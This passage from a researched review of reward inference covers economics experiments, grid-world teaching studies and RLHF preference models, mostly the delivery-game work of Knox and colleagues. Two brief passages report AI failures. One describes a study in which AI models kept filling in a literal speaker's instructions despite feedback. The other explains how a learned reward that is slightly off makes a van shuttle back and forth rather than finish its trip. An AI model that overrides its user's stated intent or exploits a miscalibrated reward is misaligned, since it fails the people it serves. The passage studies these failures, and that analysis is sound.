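Each of the three numbers affects the frequencies differently. A higher A makes firms more likely to enter or stay in the market in all four situations. A higher B makes them less likely to do so when the rival is in. A higher C widens the gap between how often firms stay and how often they enter. When Salz and Vespa simulated players who followed the Markov-perfect equilibrium, the method recovered all three numbers accurately.

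They also simulated players who always colluded, and only the estimate of B was wrong. Two colluding firms earn A each, but the method assumes that they chose high and earned 2A − B each. These payoffs are equal only if B equals A, so with A at 0.25, the method should estimate B at about 0.25 instead of 0.60. In the simulations it gave 0.24. Because colluding firms are little affected by each other's presence, the method infers that competition does little harm.

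### The estimates were far off

Real participants responded to the payoffs in the way the equilibrium predicts. They stayed in the market more often than they entered it, were keener to be in when their rival was out, and were keener when A was larger. All 60 comparisons of this kind went in the predicted direction, 50 of them significantly. The payoff estimates were poor all the same:

| True A | Quantity choice | Estimated A | Estimated B (true 0.60) | Estimated C (true 0.15) |
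|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | yes | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| 0.40 | no | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| 0.25 | yes | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| 0.25 | no | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| 0.05 | yes | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.53 |
| 0.05 | no | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.43 |

Collusion explains part of the error in B. The estimate was at least twice as high when participants could not choose quantities, and the difference was significant when A was 0.05 or 0.25. But even then it was only about a third of the true value. Salz and Vespa also ran the method with the actual frequencies of participants' quantity choices. This raised the estimates of B by 0.04 to 0.06, but they were still far too low.

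Collusion did less damage than in the simulations because it seldom lasted. Where the threat of retaliation could sustain it, about half of the participants chose the low quantity in the first round, but only slightly more than a quarter of participants were in pairs where both did. Once an attempt failed, most players went back to the high quantity. The participants could not talk to each other, and successful cartels usually depend on communication or side payments. The finding therefore applies to tacit collusion and may not hold for firms that make illegal agreements.

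### Predicting the other versions

To predict play under a different A, Salz and Vespa multiplied their estimate of A by the true ratio of the new value to the old and left B and C unchanged. They then compared a firm's predicted value, meaning its expected future earnings, with its value under the behaviour they observed in the version with the new A. The table shows the average percentage error across the four situations.

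| A in the data | A in the prediction | Error with quantity choice | Error without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.25 | 38% | 41% |
| 0.40 | 0.05 | 69% | 65% |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 82% | 84% |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 65% | 51% |
| 0.05 | 0.40 | 949% | 716% |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 622% | 326% |

In the first four rows, the errors are large but mostly similar with and without the quantity choice, so collusion cannot be the main reason for them. The enormous errors in the last two rows come largely from the multiplication. Without the quantity choice, the method estimated A as 0.08 when it was actually 0.05. Multiplying this estimate by eight gives a prediction of 0.64 for an A of 0.40. If A were 0.64, every firm would enter at once and never leave, but in the experiment, firms outside the market entered less than half of the time. Salz and Vespa consider the comparison misleading in these cases.

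In a second set of predictions, they isolated the effect of collusion by taking A and C from the behaviour they were trying to predict and carrying over only B, the one number that collusion distorts. The errors now ranged from 6% to 24% with the quantity choice and from 1% to 9% without it. By this measure, collusion added at most 15 percentage points to the error, and never more than a third of the error that full collusion produced in simulations.

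These errors were smaller even though the estimates of B were badly wrong. Without the quantity choice, the method put B at about 0.2 in all three versions, and using this figure from one version to predict behavior in another did little harm. When an estimate is wrong in the same way under the old and new rules, predictions can be almost unaffected. The mistake is still just as serious for someone who wants to know how much a rival's presence really costs a firm. A method of reward inference therefore needs to pass the third step even if it passes the fourth.

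### Firms that stayed put

Participants entered and left the market too rarely. Salz and Vespa call this inertia, and it was the main source of error.

Suppose that being in the market next round is worth 0.6 more than being out. A firm in the market should take any exit payment above 0.6. All payments between 0 and 1 are equally likely, so it should leave 40% of the time. If it leaves only 20% of the time, the estimated value of staying is 0.8, because a firm that turned down every payment below 0.8 would leave that often.

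Now take a firm outside the market. With a fixed fee of 0.15, it should enter when the random part of the fee is below 0.45, or 45% of the time. If it enters only 25% of the time, the estimator infers that entry is worth 0.25 after the fixed fee. The only way to reconcile this with a value of 0.8 is to set the fixed fee at 0.55. (The example ignores the rival's reactions, which the full method takes into account.)

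The participants behaved much like this. In equilibrium, the share of firms that stay exceeds the share that enter by about 20 percentage points. In the experiment, the gap was between 45 and 56 points, and the estimates of C were between 0.43 and 0.56. The effect of inertia on the estimate of A depended on whether participants were slow to leave or slow to enter. When A was 0.05, they mainly left too rarely, which made the market look more attractive than it was. When A was 0.40, they mainly entered too rarely, and the estimate was too low.

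Inertia did not fade over the 16 games. Risk aversion can't explain it either, because a risk-averse participant would want to be in the market more often in all four situations, and these participants entered too little. Salz and Vespa suggest that people found it hard to work out the best cut-off and were cautious to avoid selling too cheaply or paying too much to enter. This caution cost them little. At a quarter of a cent per point, somebody who turned down an exit payment 10 points above the best cut-off gave up about 2.5 cents. Even a slight reluctance to switch could have outweighed that, so the payments may not have met Smith's dominance condition.

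Their preferred correction adds a fourth number to the model, a bonus for staying where one is. The participant counts the bonus in her current decision but does not expect to receive it in later rounds. With this addition, the estimates of B rose to between 0.47 and 0.89, and those of C fell to between 0.04 and 0.23. By the researchers' count, prediction errors fell in ten of twelve cases. When data from an A of 0.05 were used to predict play at 0.40 without the quantity choice, the error fell from 716% to 31%. Other predictions hardly improved. For example, the error in predicting from 0.40 to 0.25 with the quantity choice fell from 38% to 35%.

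An economist studying a real market could not apply this correction in exactly the same way. When A was 0.05, Salz and Vespa gave the bonus only to firms already in the market, because they could tell from the true payoffs that the inertia was mostly among those firms. They also tried a bonus that participants do expect to receive in later rounds. This brought the estimate of C close to its true value but left the estimate of B far too low in most versions.

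The greater success of the short-sighted bonus weakly suggests that inertia was a mistake, since a participant with a stable dislike of switching would presumably expect to dislike it in the next round too. But Salz and Vespa chose this model because it fitted best, and they did not design the experiment to find the cause of inertia. They also gave inertia more prominence in the published article than in the 2019 paper. The 2019 abstract mentions only the modest errors due to collusion, while the published abstract adds that inertia can lead to large prediction errors.

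### Different rules and unpaid costs

The method also assumes that everybody follows the same rule, but the quantity choices suggest otherwise. When A was 0.25, Salz and Vespa attributed about 40% of the play to a strategy of always choosing high, and about a third to a strategy of choosing low until the other player chooses high.

Houser, Keane and McCabe (2004), in *Behavior in a Dynamic Decision Problem*, developed a statistical procedure that looks for such groups instead of assuming that everyone follows one rule. It infers from the data both how many decision rules a population uses and what they are. They applied it to participants who had practised a difficult sequential problem and then played it for money. It sorted the players into three types, including those the researchers labelled "Near Rational" and "Fatalist". All the players faced the same payoff scheme, so anyone who inferred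 their rewards by assuming they were all near-rational would have mistaken differences in how people decide for differences in what they want.

Job search is another problem with sequential decisions and a known best policy. In *Real-Time Search in the Laboratory and the Market* (Brown, Flinn and Schotter, 2011; design described in the 2009 working paper), New York University students waited at a screen for wage offers. Offers arrived at random intervals, and every second of waiting cost money. Before seeing each offer, students stated the lowest wage they would accept. Their prospects didn't change during a search, so the best minimum stayed the same. The students' first stated minimums averaged 102% of the best one, but they lowered them sharply as a search went on.

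The students might have been reacting to their accumulated costs or to the waiting itself. Because the two grow together, Brown and colleagues separated them in two further treatments. In one, students waited without paying, and in the other, they paid but received offers immediately. The lowest wages they would accept fell in both treatments, but only waiting produced a decline as steep as the original one. The students apparently found waiting increasingly burdensome, which the payoff scheme did not account for. An observer who inferred the cost of searching from their later answers would get a higher figure than the experimenters charged, but arguably a more accurate one, because it would include that burden. Salz and Vespa had no comparable treatment to show whether their participants disliked switching or merely misjudged when to do it.

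## Doing a task and showing it in grid worlds

The bidders, firms and job seekers in these experiments had no reason to care what an observer might infer from their choices. People often do care when somebody is learning from them. A cook training an assistant may make a show of washing her hands after touching raw chicken. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) tested how the intention to teach affects reward inference. They paid people to cross a small grid of tiles, either just to collect points or also to teach somebody else what the tiles were worth.

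### Coloured tiles

The researchers recruited 60 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, but lost two people's data, leaving 29 in each group. Each round ended when the participant reached a yellow tile worth 10 points. White tiles were worth nothing. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), giving eight possible reward functions. Everyone practised on all eight and then played a round with each, knowing which colours were safe. Participants earned $1 plus 2 cents a point.

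The doing group earned only what they collected. The experimenters told the showing group that another person would watch their path, without seeing the points, and then play on a different grid. The showing group expected to receive that partner's points as an extra bonus. The experimenters actually paid them as if every partner had played perfectly, so the bonus didn't depend on how well they taught. But participants had reason to believe that it did, and their behaviour should reflect that belief.

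The doing group took efficient routes. The showing group walked over several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and looped back and forth between safe colours. They revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times in the doing group. Steps on safe tiles neither won nor lost points, so these detours did not affect the score, and the two groups collected similar totals.

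Ho and colleagues then gave the paths to a standard IRL algorithm, which finds the tile values that make the observed paths most probable and does not account for teaching. Its estimates were closer to the true values when it used the showing group's paths. It may have helped that the researchers let only the goal tile have a positive value. Without that limit, the algorithm might have assigned positive values to safe tiles, as if people looped because they enjoyed standing on them.

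People also choose informative paths when they hardly need to. In a simpler experiment with 59 participants, the only thing to show was which of three places held the reward, and walking there was enough to show it. To reach a goal up and to the right, a participant could go up first or go right first, which also led towards another possible reward location. For the two goals where the route could make a difference, people showing the task took the more revealing route in an average of 1.82 of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for people doing it.

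### What a detour reveals

The following grid has an orange tile whose value the observer doesn't know.

| White | Orange | White |
|:-:|:-:|:-:|
| Start | White | Goal |

The shortest path takes two steps along the bottom row and makes sense whether orange is safe or dangerous. The path over the top takes four steps and crosses the orange tile, which would be an odd choice if orange carried a 2-point penalty.

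Suppose the walker dislikes each step as much as losing half a point, and chooses between the two paths by the Boltzmann rule with β at 1 per point. If orange is safe, the detour is 1 point worse than the direct path, and she takes it 27% of the time. If orange is dangerous, the detour is 3 points worse, and she takes it 5% of the time. An observer who starts at 50:50 and sees her take the direct path should lower the probability that orange is safe only to 0.731/(0.731 + 0.953), or 43%. If she takes the detour, the observer should raise it to 0.269/(0.269 + 0.047), or 85%.

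A walker who wants to teach can work this out and choose her path accordingly. In the model that Ho and colleagues use, the probability that she takes a path is proportional to

[P(true reward | path)]^α,

where P is the belief of an observer who assumes that she is just doing the task. At α = 0 she picks at random, and a large α means that she nearly always picks the most informative path. With α at 4, the walker in this example takes the detour 94% of the time if orange is safe and 0.5% of the time if it is dangerous.

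An observer who knows that the demonstrator is teaching can also learn a lot from the direct path. If orange were safe, she would almost certainly have walked over it to show that. The observer's probability that orange is safe therefore falls to 6%.

### Purpose is not a kind of error

The tile values were the same for both groups, so a method that attributes every departure from the best route to noise has to treat the showing group as unusually error-prone. Ho and colleagues tested this explanation by fitting the Boltzmann model to the showing group separately, which allowed it a lower β. The teaching model still described the group's paths better, because participants left the best route where doing so was informative, not at random as a low β predicts.

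One could object that the reward did change, because the showing group also expected to earn their partner's points. That is correct, and it suggests how to extend the model. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, use a later version from Ho's group in which the person's reward for each step is

r + κ · (increase in the observer's belief in the true reward),

where r is the payment from the tiles. A κ of zero describes somebody who is only doing the task. The rationality model now needs to cover purpose as well as error, and an experimenter can influence each of them separately, κ through the instructions and β through the stakes. An observer outside the laboratory often has to guess both.

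In *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) reported the tile experiment in more detail and fitted such models to each participant. The plain doing model was adequate for the doing group (p = 0.15) but clearly inadequate for the showing group. They also showed the recorded paths to new people and asked which colours were safe. The odds of a correct answer were about 1.5 times as high for paths from the showing group. Telling the viewers that the walker was trying to communicate multiplied the odds by only 1.14.

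In a second experiment with 80 participants, showing could cost money. Players lost one point for each step and 10 for each red tile, and green tiles sometimes carried them over the next tile. On some rounds this happened three quarters of the time, and on others one quarter. People in the showing group won or lost 50 points depending on whether a partner could tell which kind of round it was. They jumped more often than the doing group and took more jumps that risked landing on red. Someone who mistook these risks for ordinary play would underestimate the penalty for red tiles when trying to infer it.

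More recent work studies other reasons why one reward can produce different behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who is still finding out how to get what she wants, so her choices change while her preferences stay the same. In *InterPReT* (2026), 34 people, most with little or no experience of developing AI, taught a simulated car to drive and were paid according to how well it drove. Some demonstrated separate stretches of the track because they could not reliably finish a lap, so their demonstrations depended on their skill as well as their goal.

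### Should a learner assume that people are teaching?

If people teach, a learner that expects teaching can get more out of their behaviour. If they don't, it will read too much into it. Milli and Dragan asked which mistake is worse, and argued that it is safer to assume that people are just doing the task. (They call such people literal, and those who teach pedagogic.)

Suppose a learner watches the walker in the orange-tile example and must later either cross an orange tile or lose 1.5 points by walking round it. The table shows how many points the learner loses on average if orange is equally likely to be safe or dangerous.

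| | Person is doing the task | Person is teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Learner assumes doing | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Learner assumes teaching | 1.31 | 0.80 |

The learner that assumes the person is only doing the task always crosses orange, because it never becomes confident enough of danger to walk around. It loses 2 points half of the time. The learner that assumes the person is teaching walks around whenever it has seen the person take the direct path. This works well if the person was teaching, but a person who was only doing the task takes the direct path 73% of the time even when orange is safe, and the learner then loses 1.5 points by walking around unnecessarily.

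Milli and Dragan prove that the four cases have the same ranking in any task where the person and the learner share a payoff. The proof has three steps:

1. When the person is teaching, the learner that assumes teaching does at least as well as the other, because it is the best response to her.
2. When the learner assumes doing, a teaching person achieves at least as much as a doing person, because she has adapted her behaviour to that learner.
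3. When the person is doing the task, the learner that assumes doing does at least as well as the other, because it is the best response to her.

It follows that wrongly assuming a person is teaching never turns out better than wrongly assuming she is just doing the task. The proof holds even if the person is quite irrational, as long as her attempt to teach doesn't make things worse.

The practical advice does not follow as directly, because the two mistakes involve different people, one of whom is teaching, and a designer chooses only the learner. For a designer who wants the best worst case, the proof favours assuming doing, since each learner's worst case is a person who isn't teaching. A designer who cares about the average may come to the opposite conclusion. If walking round loses 1.2 points instead of 1.5, the bottom row of the table becomes 1.06 and 0.64 and the top row stays the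 same. The ranking still holds, but if half of all people teach, the average loss is 0.85 for a learner that assumes teaching and 1.00 for one that assumes doing.

Stronger evidence comes from the paths people took in the coloured-tile experiment. Milli and Dragan ran both kinds of learner on these paths and counted how often each one's best guess among the eight reward functions was right. As the proof predicts, the learner that assumes teaching did significantly worse with the doing group than the learner that assumes doing did with the showing group. More surprisingly, the learner that assumes teaching did slightly, though not significantly, worse than the other even with the showing group. It had done better in simulations, where the simulated people followed the teaching model exactly.

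Part of the reason may be that not everyone in the showing group taught. The teaching model described only 70% of them better than the doing model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with that mixture, the accuracy of the learner that assumed teaching dropped to 90%, while the other learner's accuracy hardly changed. But 90% was still higher than the other learner's accuracy in the simulations, so real teachers must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody has identified. A model that mixed doing and teaching fitted the paths much better, but giving it to the learner did not improve the learner's guesses.

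A better description of behaviour can fail to improve inference, as the logit model of auction bids already showed. Bayes' rule helps to explain why. For any model m,

m(path | reward) · P(reward) = m(reward | path) · m(path).

The first term on the left measures how well the model predicts a path when the reward is known. The right side splits this into how well the model recovers the reward and how well it predicts paths in general. A model can therefore improve its predictions by capturing how much people loop around regardless of what the tiles are worth, which doesn't help it tell rewards apart. Milli and Dragan give a numerical example in which the better predictor is worse at inferring the reward, but only because their learner considers two rewards equally likely when one accounts for six of the nine cases. With the correct starting odds, the better predictor would also be better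 at inferring the reward. This error cannot explain the tile results, because all eight reward functions were equally common.

Human observers seem less easily misled. Ho and colleagues falsely told some viewers of the doing group's paths that the walker was trying to communicate. They found no significant evidence that this information did harm, or even that it helped these viewers less than it helped viewers of the showing group's paths. Perhaps people gave the information little weight, whereas the learner that assumes it is being taught applies its model in full.

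Researchers still disagree about whether to rely on teaching. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) analyses a block-placing task in which a robot can identify the person's goal from a particular move if it assumes the person is teaching, but cannot become sure of the goal, however it interprets that move, if it assumes the person is simply doing the task. The result is theoretical and requires the person to behave as the model of teaching assumes.

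*When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) tests a similar assumption in language. Three AI models followed incomplete instructions from one speaker who expected them to fill in the gaps from context and another who meant only what she said. Even when feedback suggested that filling in the literal speaker's gaps was probably wrong, Claude filled them in 92% of cases, GPT in 79% and Gemini in 70%. Some human participants also kept filling in the gaps, but became less confident.

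A learner can also rely less on either assumption by asking questions. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives each feature of a task its own β, so that a demonstration can be informative about one feature and nearly uninformative about another. The robot then asks the person about the features that her demonstrations leave unclear. In the orange-tile example, the robot could ask about orange to resolve what the direct path leaves unclear, whether or not the walker meant to teach.

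### Giving an expert's reward to other players

Another way to test a recovered reward is to give it to new people and see whether they perform as the expert did. Rucker, Watson and colleagues (2021), in *Human Apprenticeship Learning via Kernel-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (first circulated in 2020 as *Reward Shaping for Human Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*), tried this with a 15-second web game. Targets appeared at random, about five a second, and vanished after one second. Players scored by touching them with the cursor.

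The researchers chose two players from 100 candidates: a strong one, who had touched 64 and 58 targets in two games, and a weak one, who had touched 20 and 21. Every target had been worth one point. An IRL algorithm recovered two reward functions from each player. These functions set a target's value according to its position and the cursor's speed, direction and acceleration. New players first played the ordinary game. In a second game, the recovered functions set the points for some of these players, and more valuable targets had fuller centres. The researchers measured how many targets each player touched, regardless of points.

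| Source of the points | Mean touches, first experiment | Mean touches, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| One point per target | 31.9 | 33.1 |
| Strong player, first function | 35.1 | 33.4 |
| Strong player, second function | 33.6 | 33.7 |
| Weak player, first function | 33.0 | 35.1 |
| Weak player, second function | 30.0 | 33.0 |

In the first experiment, with 1,078 players after exclusions, one of the strong player's functions significantly raised the number of touches (p = 0.035). But the researchers had assigned players to groups by the day they were recruited. In the second experiment, they assigned 2,021 players at random, and neither of the strong player's functions had a significant effect. The only significant improvement came from a function recovered from the weak player (p = 0.034). Correcting for the four functions tested would raise that p-value to about 0.14.

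Rucker and colleagues take the two experiments together as support for the method, noting that each effect had the same direction in both. This support is weak, and the design has other weaknesses as a test of reward recovery. Players received a flat 10 or 20 cents, so they had no financial reason to pursue the points. The researchers also cut off extreme values and smoothed the display to make the points readable, and they acknowledge that the altered functions no longer implied the expert's behaviour.

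A clear success would have shown that the recovered function contained something useful about playing well, in a form other people could follow, which could be valuable for training. It would not have shown that the expert was pursuing that function. Points that direct attention to easy targets might help a beginner even if the expert never thought about them. A function that paid people for doing exactly what the expert did, like one of the absurd rewards in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, would pass the test perfectly if people could follow it, but it would reveal nothing about why she did it. A failure would also be ambiguous, since new players may be unable to read the points or move fast enough to collect them.

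The experts' instructed goal in this game was one point per target, wherever the target was and however the cursor moved, so the researchers could have compared the recovered functions with it directly. *CRED* (2026), which presents a method for choosing pairs of robot routes to ask people about, makes this kind of comparison. Its participants learned from the instructions what mattered in each task, for example that the robot could cross grass but might use more energy there. The researchers then measured how closely the reward inferred from the participants' choices correlated with the one the instructions implied.

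## Choosing between routes in a delivery game

People can also reveal what they want by comparing routes that somebody else has taken, as the participants in *CRED* did. Developers of AI systems collect many such comparisons for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a person picks the better of two samples of behaviour and an algorithm searches for a reward function that would explain the picks. The rationality model here is a rule for how somebody with a given reward function compares two samples. Since an influential 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, most work has assumed that people add up the reward within each sample and tend to choose the larger total. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this assumption in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), using people who knew the payoffs of a delivery game.

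### The game and the judges

A van moves around a ten-by-ten grid of streets, one square at a time. Participants learned the payoffs as dollars the van gained or lost, and the goal was to make as much money as possible.

| What happens | Effect on the van's earnings |
|---|---|
| Reaching the destination, which ends the trip | +$50 |
| Hitting a sheep, which ends the trip | −$50 |
| Moving on white road | −$1 |
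| Moving on brick | −$2 |
| Coin on the square | +$1 |
| Roadblock on the square | −$1 |

Coins stay in place after the van collects them, but each coin at most offsets the cost of driving on that road, so the van can't make money by driving in circles.

The participants read the rules and practised on maps that each taught one or two rules. They then drove the van twice on the map used in the experiment. After that, each person compared 40 to 50 pairs of short route segments, most of them three moves long. They could choose the left or right segment, call them the same, or say that they couldn't tell. The researchers discarded the "can't tell" answers.

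The researchers recruited 143 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept 50, who had made 1,812 judgements. They dropped 58 people for scoring below 4.5 out of 7 on a quiz about the rules, and another 35 for preferring a segment in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it did not. Both models under test predict that people will avoid the sheep, so the second check doesn't obviously favour either. But it will make both models look better, because it removes people whose judgements neither could explain.

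Everyone received $5 regardless of their answers, so the payment did not meet Smith's saliency condition. People could choose a route because they liked how it looked without losing any money. The instructions gave them the goal, and the evidence that they adopted it comes from the quiz and the sheep.

To pay people for correct answers, the researchers would have had to define which answers were correct, and paying people to pick the segment with the larger total would have taught them one of the two models. The researchers could instead have paid each person according to how well a van drove after learning from that person's answers. They would not have had to define a correct answer, but the payment might have encouraged people to use their answers to teach, as a similar promise did in the coloured-tile experiment.

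### Totals and regret

Let S be the sum of the payoffs within a segment. The partial-return model, which is the usual one, applies the Boltzmann formula to these sums:

P(1 over 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·[S₁ − S₂])).

Knox and colleagues proposed a second model, in which people compare how far each segment falls short of the best possible driving. Let V be the most that the van can still earn from a given square. The regret of a segment is

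regret = V(start) − [S + V(end)],

and the model is

P(1 over 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·[regret₂ − regret₁])).

(The benchmark is the best play available from the starting square, not the best fixed bid as in the advertising auctions.)

Suppose two vans start from the same square, four moves along white road from the destination. The best route costs a total of $3 for the first three moves and earns $50 on the fourth, so V(start) is $47. The first van drives three squares along this route and stops beside the destination. The second drives three squares into a dead end and ends seven moves from the destination.

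| | First van | Second van |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of payoffs, S | −3 | −3 |
| Best future earnings, V(end) | 50 | 44 |
| Regret | 47 − 47 = 0 | 47 − 41 = 6 |

The partial-return model predicts an even split whatever β is, because both vans have spent $3. The regret model, with β at 0.5 per dollar, predicts that 95% of people will prefer the first van.

The two models agree if both vans start on the same square and end on the same square, because V cancels out and only the sums matter. They also agree if both vans start on the same square and finish their trips, since nothing is left to earn.

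### Which model predicted the judgements

The researchers scored each model by its average cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each answer. A lower loss is better, and a model that always predicts 50:50 scores 0.693. They chose the scale of the rewards, which serves as β, using nine tenths of the data and calculated the loss on the remaining tenth, repeating this so that each tenth was held out once.

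| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.693 |
| Partial return | 0.620 |
| Regret | 0.573 |
| Regret with its three parts weighted freely | 0.548 |

The regret model did better, but neither did very well. A model that gave every actual answer a probability of about 54% would have a loss of 0.620, and one that gave about 56% would have a loss of 0.573. The losses are high partly because the researchers deliberately chose many pairs on which the models disagree. Answers of "same" also count as half a vote for each side, and no model can score below 0.693 on those. With 1,812 judgements, even a small gap is strong evidence, although the judgements came from only 50 people.

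The last row of the table comes from a model with separate weights for the value of the starting square, the payoffs along the way and the value of the final square. In the regret model, these weights have equal size. The fitted weights were in the ratio −0.53 to 1 to 0.94, so people gave the value of the final square almost as much weight as the payoffs, but gave the value of the starting square only about half as much.

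Suppose one van starts ten moves from the destination and drives three of them by the best route, while another starts four moves away and wastes three in a dead end. Both have spent $3 and are now seven moves away. The first van's route has a regret of 0, and the second's has a regret of 6. With the fitted weights, a judge prefers the first van about 75% of the time. If the starting square counted as much as the payoffs, the judge would prefer it 88% of the time.

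Knox and colleagues also tried adding to the models a fixed chance that a person answers at random, as the distracted chooser did. This didn't reduce any model's loss. The checks had already removed many inattentive people, so random answers may still matter in samples without such checks.

People probably did not calculate V. The researchers designed the game so that bad driving would be easy to spot and the best route hard to find. On most of the map, V depends largely on distance from the destination, so someone who simply liked to see a van get closer to it would give similar answers. Since nobody earned anything by judging the money correctly, the data can't distinguish that preference from a rough estimate of regret.

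### Which model recovered a useful reward

Next, the researchers hid the payoffs and used each model to infer them from the judgements. They computed the best way to drive under the inferred payoffs and scored that driving by the true payoffs, on a scale where 0 is random driving and 1 is the best possible.

With about 180 or more judgements, both models always produced driving that scored above 0.9, and the regret model's average score was almost always slightly higher. When the researchers split the data into smaller sets of about 18 to 90 judgements each, the regret model produced driving that scored above 0.9 more often.

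The result was more extreme when they used only the first batch of 1,437 judgements. The regret model scored 0.999 and the partial-return model scored −12.7, far worse than random driving. In this batch, the two segments in a pair always had the same number of paid moves. Suppose each move on white road earned $1 instead of costing $1. Both vans in the earlier example would then total +3 instead of −3, and the partial-return model would still predict an even split. It can't distinguish these two rewards, even though under the second one the best plan is to drive around forever and never arrive. The regret model can distinguish them because finishing a trip would be a serious mistake under the second reward, and people did not judge it that way.

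Knox and colleagues collected a second batch specifically to help the partial-return model, including pairs in which one van finishes earlier than the other. The score of −12.7 therefore depends heavily on which pairs people saw. It shows that the model learns too little from some sets of judgements, which is a separate weakness from describing people's judgements inaccurately.

The researchers also proved that the partial-return model can fail even with unlimited data. Consider a gamble with an even chance of winning a prize or losing $10, and a safe option worth nothing. A judge who compares totals without error prefers winning to the safe option and the safe option to losing, whether the prize is $9 or $11, so her judgements can't be used to tell whether the gamble is worth taking. A judge who compares regret evaluates the decision, so the model uses the gamble's average outcome instead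 of the actual one. If the prize is $11, she prefers the gamble even when it loses, and if the prize is $9, she prefers the safe option even to a win. If the first judge made Boltzmann errors, their frequency would depend on the size of the prize, which would help with the inference. But the inference would then depend on people making errors exactly as the formula assumes.

In simulations on 100 random maps, each model learned from artificial judges who followed it exactly. With 30 judgements, the regret model led to near-optimal driving on 83 maps and the partial-return model on 73. When the researchers swapped the judges, the partial-return model performed better with judges who used regret than the regret model did with judges who used partial return. The regret model is the better choice if people judge roughly as it assumes, but its performance drops more if they don't, much like that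 of the learner that assumes it is being taught.

### When regret is mistaken for reward

If people judge by regret, most RLHF systems have been misinterpreting their judgements. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) works out what such a system learns. The system assigns each move a number so that the sums over the segments explain the judgements. When the judgements come from regret, each number is that move's regret with the sign reversed. This quantity, called the optimal advantage, measures how much worse a move is than the best one available.

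In the dead-end example, each wrong move has a regret of 2, because it costs $1 to drive in and another $1 to come back. The system therefore learns a "reward" of −2 for each wrong move and 0 for each right one, including the move that reaches the destination, so the learned reward includes neither the cost of the road nor the $50 prize.

A van that maximises these numbers still drives perfectly, because the best possible total from any square is 0 and the van can only get it by making the best move every time. Knox and colleagues prove this for any game and suggest that it helps explain why RLHF works well in practice despite an inaccurate model of people. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026), one of several recent works that treat both models as standard, cites the result to justify using the partial-return method on judgements based on regret.

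The proof requires exact numbers, but numbers learned from a limited set of judgements won't be exact. Suppose every number comes out 1.5 too high, an error that can't be detected from judgements about segments of equal length. Right moves are then worth 1.5 and wrong moves −0.5. A van that moves one square forward and one square back earns 1 point each time, so it does better by shuttling back and forth forever than by finishing the trip. Knox and colleagues found that the damage depends on loops like this one. They recommend having the van take the move with the highest number on each square. This works in the example because adding 1.5 to every move doesn't change which one is best.

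Even a table with exact numbers for right and wrong moves is a poor record of what somebody wants, because it becomes useless when the destination moves to another square. The true payoffs still apply on the new map. Anyone predicting behaviour under new rules, as economists do with car taxes, therefore needs the payoffs themselves.

### Changing the judges instead of the model

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make people judge in the way a chosen model assumes, rather than take the usual approach of looking for a model that describes people better. They used the delivery game and compared each group they steered towards a model with an unsteered control group.

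In the first experiment, with 39 to 43 people per group, one group saw each segment's total on the screen and another saw its regret, labelled "opportunity cost". The researchers didn't tell them to use these figures. In the second, with 10 people per group, participants learned to calculate the total or the best score still possible, practised choosing by it, and received feedback. The researchers then repeated this training with new participants but asked them to judge paths in a different game, which had a spaceship and new payoffs. In another experiment, with 9 people per group, they changed only the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", and the others answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

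The table shows the percentage of judgements that each model predicted correctly when the researchers assumed no random error.

| What changed | Partial return: control | Partial return: steered | Regret: control | Regret: steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figures on screen | 48.6 | 75.3 | 55.9 | 75.8 |
| Training | 53.7 | 75.5 | 68.8 | 75.4 |
| Training, then a new game | 60.0 | 86.3 | 72.9 | 72.6 |
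| Wording of the question | 54.8 | 65.2 | 69.9 | 68.7 |

Steering people towards totals worked in all four cases. Steering them towards regret worked when they saw the figures or received training for the same game, but not in the new game or through the question alone. People in the new game who had learned to use regret found it harder to concentrate and were less sure of their calculations, so they may have been tired. They also had less room to improve, because the control groups were already closer to the regret model.

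A further experiment added tunnels that sent the van to a random place, so a good decision could end badly. The researchers tried one question about the quality of decisions and another meant to draw attention to where the van ended up. Neither question moved people significantly towards the model it was meant to promote, and the second unexpectedly moved them towards the regret model.

These significance tests deserve some caution because they treat judgements as separate observations, although in most of the experiments only 9 or 10 people supplied all the judgements in a group. The comprehension checks also removed 1 of the 11 people who learned to use regret, but 9 of 19 in each of the other two trained groups. Training in regret may have helped people understand the game, but the exclusions may also have left different kinds of people in the groups.

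The control groups also provide a check on the 2022 finding. Everyone in the first experiment, including the controls, saw the regret of their own driving while they practised. That experiment followed the 2022 procedure, and its control group, with 50 people over two rounds, may be the original sample. If so, the 2022 participants had already seen regret, the quantity that best explained their judgements. They were also asked "Which shows better behavior?", which arguably prompts people to judge decisions. The later control groups saw only a running total during practice and answered a more neutral question, yet the regret model still predicted their judgements better, by 13 to 15 percentage points. This supports the original finding, but it comes from the same research group, and nobody else appears to have repeated the study.

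### Is the model then true of people?

The training got people to fit a model, but it did not show that the model had described them beforehand. For partial return, the evidence suggests that it had not. After the training, the researchers asked people how often they agreed that the better path was always the one their model favoured. On a scale from 1 to 7, those taught partial return, who had learned to use totals, averaged 4.2, so many of them had followed a rule they only half believed. Those who had learned to use regret averaged 6.3.

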